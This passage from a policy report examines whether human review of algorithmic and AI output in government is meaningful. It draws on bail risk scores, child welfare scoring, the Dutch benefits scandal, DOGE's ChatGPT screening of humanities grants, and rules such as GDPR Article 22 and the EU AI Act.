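The preference for expert review could reduce scrutiny. Participants read only that experts would review the content, not how long the review would take or whether the experts would open the sources. A minister who sees "reviewed by experts" on a paper may reasonably check it less herself, even if the review was as quick as the one in the Scottish consultation.

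### Dividing a public budget

Only one experiment in this group involved allocating public money, and its participants were ordinary users. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Fisher and colleagues, who found that people who interacted with a biased model shifted their decisions about public resources towards its bias. This happened regardless of their political affiliation, and mostly without their noticing.

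If that holds for officials, selective adherence gives them little protection. An official who resists whatever contradicts his beliefs would be hard to push away from them, but Fisher's participants moved towards the model's bias even when it differed from their politics. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that chatbots tended to draw people away from their first leaning, especially people who used AI often. The Dutch result may differ because a stereotype about a person works differently from an opinion about spending, or because a single score comes without arguments.

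The low stakes in all these studies make it hard to predict how officials would behave at work. No teacher lost her job because of the participants' answers, and the cadets got a small course credit for finishing, whatever they answered. Officials whose careers depend on a paper might check it more carefully, but they also have other papers to clear and may have less time for each. The caseworkers had nothing else to do and spent about 37 seconds on each question, but they couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

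The caseworker study is the best guide to whether an official will notice a wrong figure, because its questions had verified answers and its participants did similar work every week. Fisher's budget decisions are closer to the choice between the rebate and the grant, which has no single correct answer. But a minister reading an options paper compares several courses of action, and none of these experiments gave public servants a machine-written list of policies to choose from.

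## What happened when public agencies relied on machine output

For more than two decades, public agencies have given staff machine-generated scores to use in decisions about jail, child protection and benefits. Agency records rarely show what the same staff would have decided without the tool, but they cover real decisions with real consequences, made by people who had time to get used to it. Some staff overrode the machine most of the time, while others changed its output in fewer than 1% of cases.

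### Judges who overrode the score

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require payment first. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when making this decision, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without payment unless the judge gave a reason not to.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases. If judges had followed the risk assessments' recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released without paying bail. Only 29% were, so judges overrode at least two-thirds of the recommendations to release. The law requiring judges to consider the assessments changed how they set bail at first, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and over time judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and offences before trial also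 rose.

The overrides were uneven across counties and racial groups. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Black and white defendants in Kentucky were about equally likely to be released without paying bail before the law. Afterwards, the rate rose to a little over 25% for Black defendants and more than 35% for white defendants. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode them more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in detention once she allowed for regional trends. The two results are compatible because Albright studied the first bail decision while Stevenson studied who stayed in jail, and because part of the gap Albright found came from differences between counties.

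In Virginia, judges see a risk score when they sentence people for some felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Racial gaps grew in the courts that seemed to use the score most. Age explains part of the disappointing result. The tool rated young people as high risk because they reoffend more, but judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency.

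Those judges may have understood the score and still had good reason to depart from it, since they cared about blame as well as prediction. A minister who accepts that insulation is the best value for money but picks the grant anyway is doing the same thing.

It is hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or how a policy option that a minister rejected would have turned out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem by comparing bail judges who had similar cases but released different shares of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant information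 that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to dramatic events.

The judges clearly had the power to change the outcome. For most of them, using it didn't make the decisions better.

### Call workers who caught wrong scores

Staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. If the score is very high, a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

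In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers used a tool that scored the risk in reports of possible abuse or neglect. For a while, a technical fault made it miscalculate some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones and looked at what the workers decided. Workers' decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they followed a score less often when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

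They could do this without knowing about the fault because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, so some wrong scores would have looked odd. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, who had only their memory of the rules, couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. An official who has the ministry's own insulation trial open on her screen is in a position like that of the Allegheny staff, but if she has only the draft, she is closer to the Los Angeles caseworkers. Even in Allegheny, a wrong score that fit the call and the file could easily have gone unnoticed.

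Discretion also narrowed a racial gap there. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions cut it to 9. The contrast with Kentucky suggests that the effect on fairness of letting people override a machine depends on what they know and which cases they choose to override.

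Snow (2021), in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, interviewed frontline public workers about how they used such tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence on deference, because people can misremember what they checked, as some of the airline pilots did. Still, Snow's findings agree with the decisions recorded in Allegheny, and they count against the idea that agency workers normally defer to scoring tools.

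### Clerks who left the profile alone

Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. A clerk asked scripted questions, the computer calculated a profile from the answers, and the profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, those classed as furthest from finding work, qualified for very little.

Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

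A moderate override rate reveals little about the quality of a review, as the three officials with the same 10% rate showed. But a rate this low limits how much the review can have achieved. The table counts every change as a corrected error, which is a generous assumption.

| Share of profiles the tool got wrong | Errors in 10,000 profiles | Largest share clerks could have corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
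| 1% | 100 | 58% |
| 5% | 500 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6% |

So the clerks' review could have been worth something only if the tool was almost always right, which seems unlikely for a short questionnaire about people's lives. The researchers attributed the low rate partly to trust in the computer, which was believed to be objective, but also to lack of time and fear of how supervisors would react.

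The official figure for overrides may understate the clerks' influence, because they also entered the answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have recorded an answer differently, and this would not have counted as an override. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified which data the job centres collected.

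### A review without reasons

The Dutch tax authority also had people check what its model flagged. From 2013, the model scored childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud, and a nationality other than Dutch raised the score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the riskiest applications went to an official for manual review, but the official received no information about why the model had scored them so high.

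Such a review can hardly clear anyone, because an official who knows that the system flagged a family, but not why, can't check whether the flag was justified. He can only look for problems, and most long forms contain some. He might find a missing signature or a small contribution that the parents hadn't paid. The authority could then reclaim the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, under a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court accepted until 2019.

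People made that rule and also started some of the worst cases. In the best-known case, an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency. Better review of the model's scores would have spared some families a false suspicion, but it wouldn't have changed what happened to a family once an official found a small mistake.

The equivalent in a policy paper is option B labelled "high risk" without a reason. An official reviewing that label has no reasoning to test, and he will probably find some risk in option B if he looks for one.

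### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The case closest to a policy choice involves the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds work such as research, documentaries and exhibitions. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, ended more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million.

After the president ordered an end to funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), two young DOGE staffers used ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to cut, according to Ascher (2026) in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*. They gave it descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters, or about 20 words, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s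 cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The staffers didn't tell ChatGPT what they meant by DEI.

ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum hoped to create an "inclusive" experience. It flagged a study of how the plastics industry influenced city policy and gave "#DEI" as the explanation. It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white militia killed Black citizens of Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights.

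The staffers also searched the descriptions for particular words. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, reports searches for "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay" but none for "white" or "heterosexual".

The words "relate at all" in the prompt determined much of the policy. If the prompt had asked whether DEI was a grant's main purpose, the whaling museum would probably have kept its money. An options paper would have had to compare the two tests and state how many grants each would end. Someone with the authority to choose could then have seen how much the difference mattered.

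Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, held that authority, but DOGE put his signature on the termination letters. Of the four kinds of control, he had little more than nominal legal authority.

Most of this became public only because the grantees sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government first produced 23 documents to account for some 1,400 grant terminations. Judge Colleen McMahon found these incomplete and ordered the government to produce more, partly because the shared spreadsheet in which officials had sorted the grants was missing. In January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 documents.

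The judge decided the case on 7 May 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion And Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment because DOGE had chosen which grants to end based on the viewpoints it saw in them. She also held that they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had sorted grants by race, sex, religion and similar traits, and that Congress had never given DOGE the power to end NEH grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else, but didn't order it to pay the grants immediately.

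The government argued that ChatGPT's answers only provided "context" and had not tainted the final decisions. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." According to Ascher, McMahon reasoned that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion, and then adopted ChatGPT's labels and explanations to justify ending grants, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

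On that reasoning, a minister's department couldn't disown the £350 because a model produced it. But the ruling settles who is responsible for machine output, not whether anyone examined it. The court held the government responsible even though nobody seems to have checked why the whaling museum was on the list.

ChatGPT probably mattered less to the legal result than the publicity suggests. DOGE's lack of authority would have invalidated the terminations even if two people had carefully read every application. Federal courts in California took a similar view of the First Amendment in a separate case. Lawyers for the University of California said agencies in that case had found grants to cancel by searching for keywords. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. The refusal leaves in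 place a finding that the cancellations were likely unlawful, but it does not endorse the lower courts' reasoning.

The chatbot did provide unusually clear evidence, because it recorded a reason for each grant decision, which officials who discriminate rarely do.

Ascher may overstate ChatGPT's role when he says that DOGE adopted its output wholesale as the basis for all of the terminations. By his count, ChatGPT processed hundreds of descriptions, and the staffers testified that they also targeted grants they thought added to the national debt.

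The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. The Constitutional Accountability Center says the appeal is still under consideration, so a higher court may reject some or all of McMahon's reasoning.

### Twenty minutes for a draft rule

The US Department of Transportation plans to use a language model to write regulations. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a report on the plan that the news organisation ProPublica published in late January. Department officials believed that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. The department's general counsel expected a draft rule to take no more than 20 minutes and reportedly said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." The aim was to produce many rules that were good enough.

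These remarks are second-hand, and Ascher, a lawyer at the group Governing for Impact, opposes the plan. He thinks they suggest that the model would make the decisions. They could also mean that officials would still choose the policy and have Gemini write the long justification that US law requires. One supporter of the plan called that justification "word salad", but it is where an agency must show that its evidence supports its choice. A careless justification can therefore hide a bad decision or explain a good one poorly.

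When AI speeds up drafting, more of the work falls to reviewers. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages. At two minutes a page, a reviewer needs ten hours to read 300 pages, 30 times as long as Gemini would need to write them. If one official produced ten such drafts in a morning, colleagues would need 100 hours to read them, not counting the time to check sources. Unless the department hired more reviewers or published fewer rules, reviewers would have to skim. Some staff already feared that their job would become proofreading what the machine wrote.

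The plan is part of a wider effort. In 2025, DOGE hoped to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations within months. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, July 2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Outsiders can't easily tell how many federal rules a model has helped write, and Ascher has urged campaigners to press the transport department to disclose its use of AI. The main public evidence is therefore the officials' stated intentions, which are a good guide to how much scrutiny the department's leaders want but not to how bad the finished rules will be.

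### Minutes, targets and blame

The simplest organisational cause of rubber-stamping is a lack of time. Polish clerks said they didn't have enough. At the NEH, spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,400 grants would have taken two people nearly six weeks of full-time work. An agency that allows less time has already decided that most cases won't be properly examined, whatever its staff think of the machine.

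Targets can discourage officials from using what time they have to check machine output. The Dutch anti-fraud effort was supposed to pay for itself out of the money it recovered, and clearing a family brought in nothing. Amnesty argues that this rewarded officials for reclaiming as much as possible, whether or not the families had done anything wrong. The transport department's wish to produce many rules quickly could have a similar effect, because a reviewer who finds a serious error delays a rule.

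Blame helps explain why the Kentucky judges and the Polish clerks behaved so differently. The public may well hear about it if a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble, so it was safer for her to override a recommendation to release. Polish clerks were safer leaving the profile alone, because they had to answer to a supervisor if they changed it and could blame the computer if they didn't.

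Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), supports this explanation. She compared Kentucky cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases in which they didn't. A recommendation for leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases, which was consistent with the idea that it protected them from blame if something went wrong. Some judges may have followed a recommendation without changing their minds, because it made acting on their existing views less risky.

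Ministry officials are seldom blamed for passing an AI-drafted paper on time, even if one of its figures proves wrong three winters later. An official who holds the paper back for a day to find the insulation trial and check the £350 figure may have to explain the delay that afternoon. If the trial supports the figure, he has found no error to justify the delay.

The attitude of superiors probably matters more than any of this, because they set deadlines and targets and assign blame. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch benefits office, examined the childminding cases and correctly concluded in a memo that the office had wronged the families and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on the memo, which became public only in 2020.

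Allegheny workers departed from wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to go against the highest ones, perhaps because their supervisors were willing to listen to reasons. Under hostile supervisors, the same approval rule would probably have produced figures similar to the Polish ones.

### Trust or cover

An agency can approve machine output without examining it because its staff trust the machine, or because the output matches what they already wanted. Only the first is automation bias, though the paperwork may look the same in both cases.

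How staff treat unwelcome output is one way to tell whether they trust a tool or are using it as cover. Staff who trust it will follow it even when it gets in the way of their plans, while those using it as cover will follow the convenient answers and ignore the others or ask again with a different prompt. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message had nothing to gain from it, so they are a fairly clear case of trust. Some of the Polish clerks believed the computer, while others were afraid of their supervisors or short of time.

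For the humanities grants, the chatbot's output seems to have served mostly as cover for a decision people had already made. The order to end DEI funding came before staff used the chatbot, the prompt was as broad as possible, and the keyword searches were consistent with the order. One staffer testified that DOGE was right to end a grant for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. He doesn't seem to have deferred to a machine against his own judgement.

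Even so, ChatGPT's output may have determined what happened to particular grants. Probably nobody at DOGE had a view on whaling museums before the chatbot returned "Yes". Officials set the policy's direction, but they left borderline cases to the tool without checking them, so its output partly determined how far the policy went.

In the Dutch benefits scandal, politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud, and the authority built its rules around suspicion. The model's output then determined which families officials suspected, and the officials had no means of disputing it.

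The two problems may need different remedies. Printing the source beside every figure would help an official who trusts a draft too much, but it wouldn't help much with a minister who has already chosen insulation and wants a paper that supports it. She could ask a model for three options, get a weak rebate and a weak grant beside her favourite, and tell parliament that she had considered the alternatives. An options paper serves her better than a single recommendation because it looks like evidence that she made a choice. She would be fully in control of the decision, but the paper would mislead the people who have to scrutinise it.

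## What rules requiring a human demand and what they can guarantee

A human-in-the-loop rule is a law or policy that requires a person to make, approve or be able to reverse a decision in which a machine is used. A signature alone would satisfy the weakest of these rules, and the letters that ended the humanities grants were all signed. Stricter rules require a person with the training and authority to reject the machine's output.

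Legislators wrote the rules requiring human involvement mostly for decisions about individuals, such as a loan or a benefit claim. As a result, few of the main rules in force or adopted by late 2026 apply to a paper that sets out policy options for a whole country. The rules still matter because a government that wanted to regulate AI-drafted options papers would probably start from them.

### When a score counts as the decision

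The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract makes necessary, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person must be able to give her own view, contest the decision and get a human to step in.

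The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an organisation avoid the rule simply by having someone approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The case was the court's first chance to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The CJEU's judgment in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. The CJEU held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an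 automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal to her, because SCHUFA would formally have decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that is said to only offer options. If ministers picked the model's top-ranked option in almost every paper, the ranking would also play a determining role, whoever signed. The judgment does not specify how much influence counts as determining. The pass-through of about 37% in the South Korean pension experiment shows a lot of influence, but much less than a score that banks nearly always follow.

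Article 22 wouldn't apply to the heating paper anyway, because it protects individuals from decisions about them, and a choice between a rebate and insulation isn't about any particular person. It could apply later, if the minister picked the £500 grant and software then decided which households were poor enough to get it.

The UK has replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Since this 2025 reform, the test has been whether a decision had meaningful human involvement. The UK's data protection regulator had already advised in 2020 that a decision could still count as solely automated if a human merely rubber-stamped it. The new test makes that idea central but, like Article 22, it concerns decisions about individuals.

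### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the oversight duties between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it.

The supplier's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. In particular, overseers must be able to:

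- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the user's duties. An organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the organisation must tell those people.

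The Act's drafters deserve credit for recognizing automation bias, since few laws name a psychological tendency. But the Act only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness isn't much protection. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions, and training didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan.

It is also hard to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess this requirement.

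An inspector can check that an override button exists and that the overseer attended a course. But someone would have to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the overseer caught to find out whether she would notice one at the end of a long day.

The Act's strictest check applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a list of names. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though such software is especially likely to be used in these areas. Working in pairs helped Skitka's students little, but the Act requires separate checks. As with several offices that draft option lists, the second check adds little if it relies on the first.

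There is no record yet of how well these rules work, because the high-risk duties have not taken effect. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit or employment decisions. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they are postponed to 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body.

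### Whether an options paper is high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. The entry closest to the heating paper, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The annex mentions heating only in connection with the safe running of the supply, according to an overview by INNOQ, a software consultancy.

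Examples published by the European Commission help to show where the line runs:

- A system that recommends whether an unemployed person should get a benefit is high-risk, even though a case handler decides.
- A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk as well.
- A tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt, provided that the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports.
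- A system that identifies flood-prone regions and suggests ways to reduce the danger falls outside the emergency services category, because it doesn't send anyone anywhere.

The flood system is the most similar of these to an AI-drafted options paper because it suggests measures for a region instead of judging a person. The exemption for medical summaries depends on the case handler going back to the reports, which people tend to stop doing once a tool has been right for a while.

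The annex also covers courts and elections. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies as high-risk a tool that drafts judgments and a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support a policy. None of its examples concerns advice to a minister, so a model that persuades the minister who decides on insulation apparently isn't high-risk, although a chatbot that persuades voters to support it could be.

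### Rules in North America

Canada's directive on automated decision-making for federal agencies, in its 2021 wording, requires that decisions with a high or very high impact have specific points at which a human can intervene, and that a human make the final decision. An AI-drafted options paper would meet the second requirement almost by definition, because the minister picks the option, but that requirement doesn't cover what the model did before she saw the paper.

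US federal guidance separates high-impact uses of AI from all others, and individual departments add their own policies. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed in February 2026, covers more ordinary drafting than the European laws do. Staff must review any AI output before it goes into an official document. Content that AI generated or significantly influenced should carry a note naming the tool, even if it only circulates internally. The policy also advises staff to keep records of their prompts, because these may be subject to freedom of information requests.

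An options paper written at the department would clearly fall under this policy. But the policy treats drafting memos and reports as a routine, low-risk use, and largely lets the reviewer decide how thorough the review should be. It recommends checking answers against independent sources, which would help with the £350. It also recommends asking the model for its references, which is a much weaker check because a model can invent those too. The policy encourages managers to explore rewards for responsible risk-taking that speeds up the use of AI. Such rewards are unlikely to go to an official who delays a paper for a day to find a trial.

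Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building frameworks that include inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and requirements for human review. He warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires of people | Does it cover the heating paper? |
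| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect on an individual | Step in and hear objections | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision about an individual without meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part, or provide safeguards | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A listed high-risk use, from December 2027 | Oversee the system, with power to override it | Apparently not |
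| Canada's directive (2021 wording) | An automated federal decision with a high impact | Intervene at set points and make the final decision | Probably not, and the minister's choice would satisfy it |
| US Interior Department policy | AI output in an official document | Review the output before official use | Yes, if that department wrote it |

### What administrative law adds

Administrative law governs how public bodies make decisions, whether or not they use a computer. Its details vary between countries, but its main requirements apply to general policy as well as individual cases, so it covers much of what the AI rules leave out.

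Limits on delegation determine who may decide. The judge in the humanities grants case relied partly on such a limit, because Congress had never given DOGE the power to end those grants. Ministers have always had officials draft papers, so using a model for a first draft is unlikely to be unlawful delegation by itself. It would be harder to defend legally if a minister adopted the model's top-ranked option without considering it.

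Duties to consult and give reasons can affect the content of a decision. In the United States, an agency proposing a regulation must publish the proposal, accept public comments and justify the final rule in light of them. Courts often check whether the agency responded. This may be the most useful legal requirement for the option list, because it lets the public propose missing options. For example, a heating engineer can suggest that the government offer boiler loans, which gives the agency a reason to explain why it didn't. The protection weakens if a model sorts the comments and omits the engineer's suggestion.

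Many options papers never go through such a process, for instance because they lead to a budget decision rather than a regulation. In court, judges mostly examine whether a decision was lawful and properly reached, and don't rule on whether a grant is better than insulation. Someone also has to sue, and the court needs records, which the government was slow to produce in the humanities case.

### Forty-one policies and three approaches

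The best-known criticism of human-in-the-loop rules is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 documents from around the world, of which 23 were proposed or passed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial American risk tools, either those used in criminal justice or the one in Allegheny County.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Main weakness, according to Green |
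| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 | A token human is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

The documents that call for meaningful input suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all relevant information instead of depending on the output. Green finds each requirement inadequate. Judges could already disagree with risk scores, and often did so to the defendant's disadvantage. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. People also give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without realising it.

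Green supports this last point with experiments in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight in simulated bail or sentencing decisions. The same could happen with an options paper that reports value for money to two decimal places and mentions the poorest households in passing. The minister would be free to care about those households, but the paper would keep drawing her attention to the value-for-money figure.

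Under some of the guidance, regulators should also treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. This could reward bad reviewers, because an override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 5% of its recommendations. A careless reviewer who rejects a random 10% would seem more independent because their override rate is twice as high.

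### Green's argument, step by step

Green's argument against these policies runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. That condition protects the public only if the person can catch the algorithm's errors and supply the judgement it lacks.
3. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. So the condition provides little protection.
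5. It nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, so governments adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.
6. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the overseer instead of the leaders who chose the tool and the company that sold it.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the third step. Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Green adds that police in London believed face matches were correct about three times as often as they were. He also cites the old problem that organisations usually adopt a machine because it outperforms their staff, and then ask those same staff to check its work.

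That problem is less severe in policy drafting. Ministries use language models largely for their speed, and an economist who knows the housing stock may well estimate savings better than the model. She can find the error in the £350 if she has the time, whereas a clerk who checks a risk score may be unable to improve on it.

For the fifth step, Green relies on examples. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, but if it does change sentences, it raises the concerns that the court wanted discretion to settle. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm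 as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

These cases show officials using human oversight to defend a tool, but they don't establish that the officials would have dropped the tool without that defence. Establishing that would require a comparison of similar governments with and without a rule requiring human oversight, and Green's survey doesn't include one. The fifth step is plausible but has less support than the third.

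### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish gave the sixth step a name in 2019, when she called the person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here a human operator who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

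A close example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the software blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but he hadn't chosen the software.

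In a ministry, the official who clears the draft is most likely to end up in this position. Suppose he has 40 minutes to clear a paper on an insulation scheme, and his name goes on it. The scheme later fails because homes save £200 a year instead of £350. The minister says she relied on her officials. The vendor points to the instruction in its terms of use to check the output. The permanent head of the ministry, who bought the tool and cut the drafting team from six people to two, points to the policy that requires human review.

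Ministers are less exposed to blame than frontline staff because they can pass it down. But an opposition party will still hold the minister responsible for the policy, which gives her some reason to ask how much time her officials had.

### How well the argument holds up

Some staff catch errors, as the Allegheny call workers did. Green mentions that study but considers the contrary evidence much larger. Both findings can hold if catching errors depends on working conditions, since the call workers had other information to compare the score with. Staff would be more likely to catch errors under a rule that required access to such independent information than under one that only required a person.

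A named person can also be useful without making decisions more accurate. Someone who loses a benefit needs somebody to appeal to, and a parliament needs somebody to question. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. This objection is strong for benefit claimants but weaker for national policy, where opposition parties, journalists and charities have the means to demand an explanation and a professional interest in doing so.

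The explanation is useful only if the named person knows the reasons. The bank in the SCHUFA case made the formal decision but couldn't explain the score behind it. An official who cleared an AI draft without opening its sources is in much the same position when a committee asks him about the boiler loans.

A more basic objection is that Green judges oversight by whether it improves decisions, but ministers have their authority because voters chose the government. They are entitled to prefer the grant to the insulation even if all their economists disagree, and even if a model has a better record than they do. For choices like this, a rule that a human must decide protects self-government more than accuracy, so Green's evidence about missed errors doesn't count against it.

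This objection seems right, but it covers only part of what a minister needs. Her authority entitles her to choose between helping the poorest households now and saving more energy later. It doesn't help her if the estimated saving is wrong or the grant is missing from the list. She then exercises the voters' mandate on a false description of the choice, and the policy may not serve the priorities they elected her to pursue. Of the senses of control set out earlier, the rule secures her legal authority but does little to secure her understanding or her influence over the list.

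### Institutional oversight

Green proposes to keep people involved in decisions but put the main burden on the institution that adopts an algorithm, before anyone uses it. He calls this institutional oversight.

In the first stage, the agency writes a public justification. It has to show that the algorithm won't be put to a use that should never be allowed, and that it suits the decision. The algorithm should have a smaller role when the decision calls for more discretion or when the algorithm is less reliable. If people are to oversee it, the agency needs evidence that they can. Green suggests starting with inexpensive experiments with lay people, then testing the tool with the staff who would use it, and monitoring it after its introduction.

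In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the plan. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For federal agencies, he suggests the same kind of public comment process that applies to regulations.

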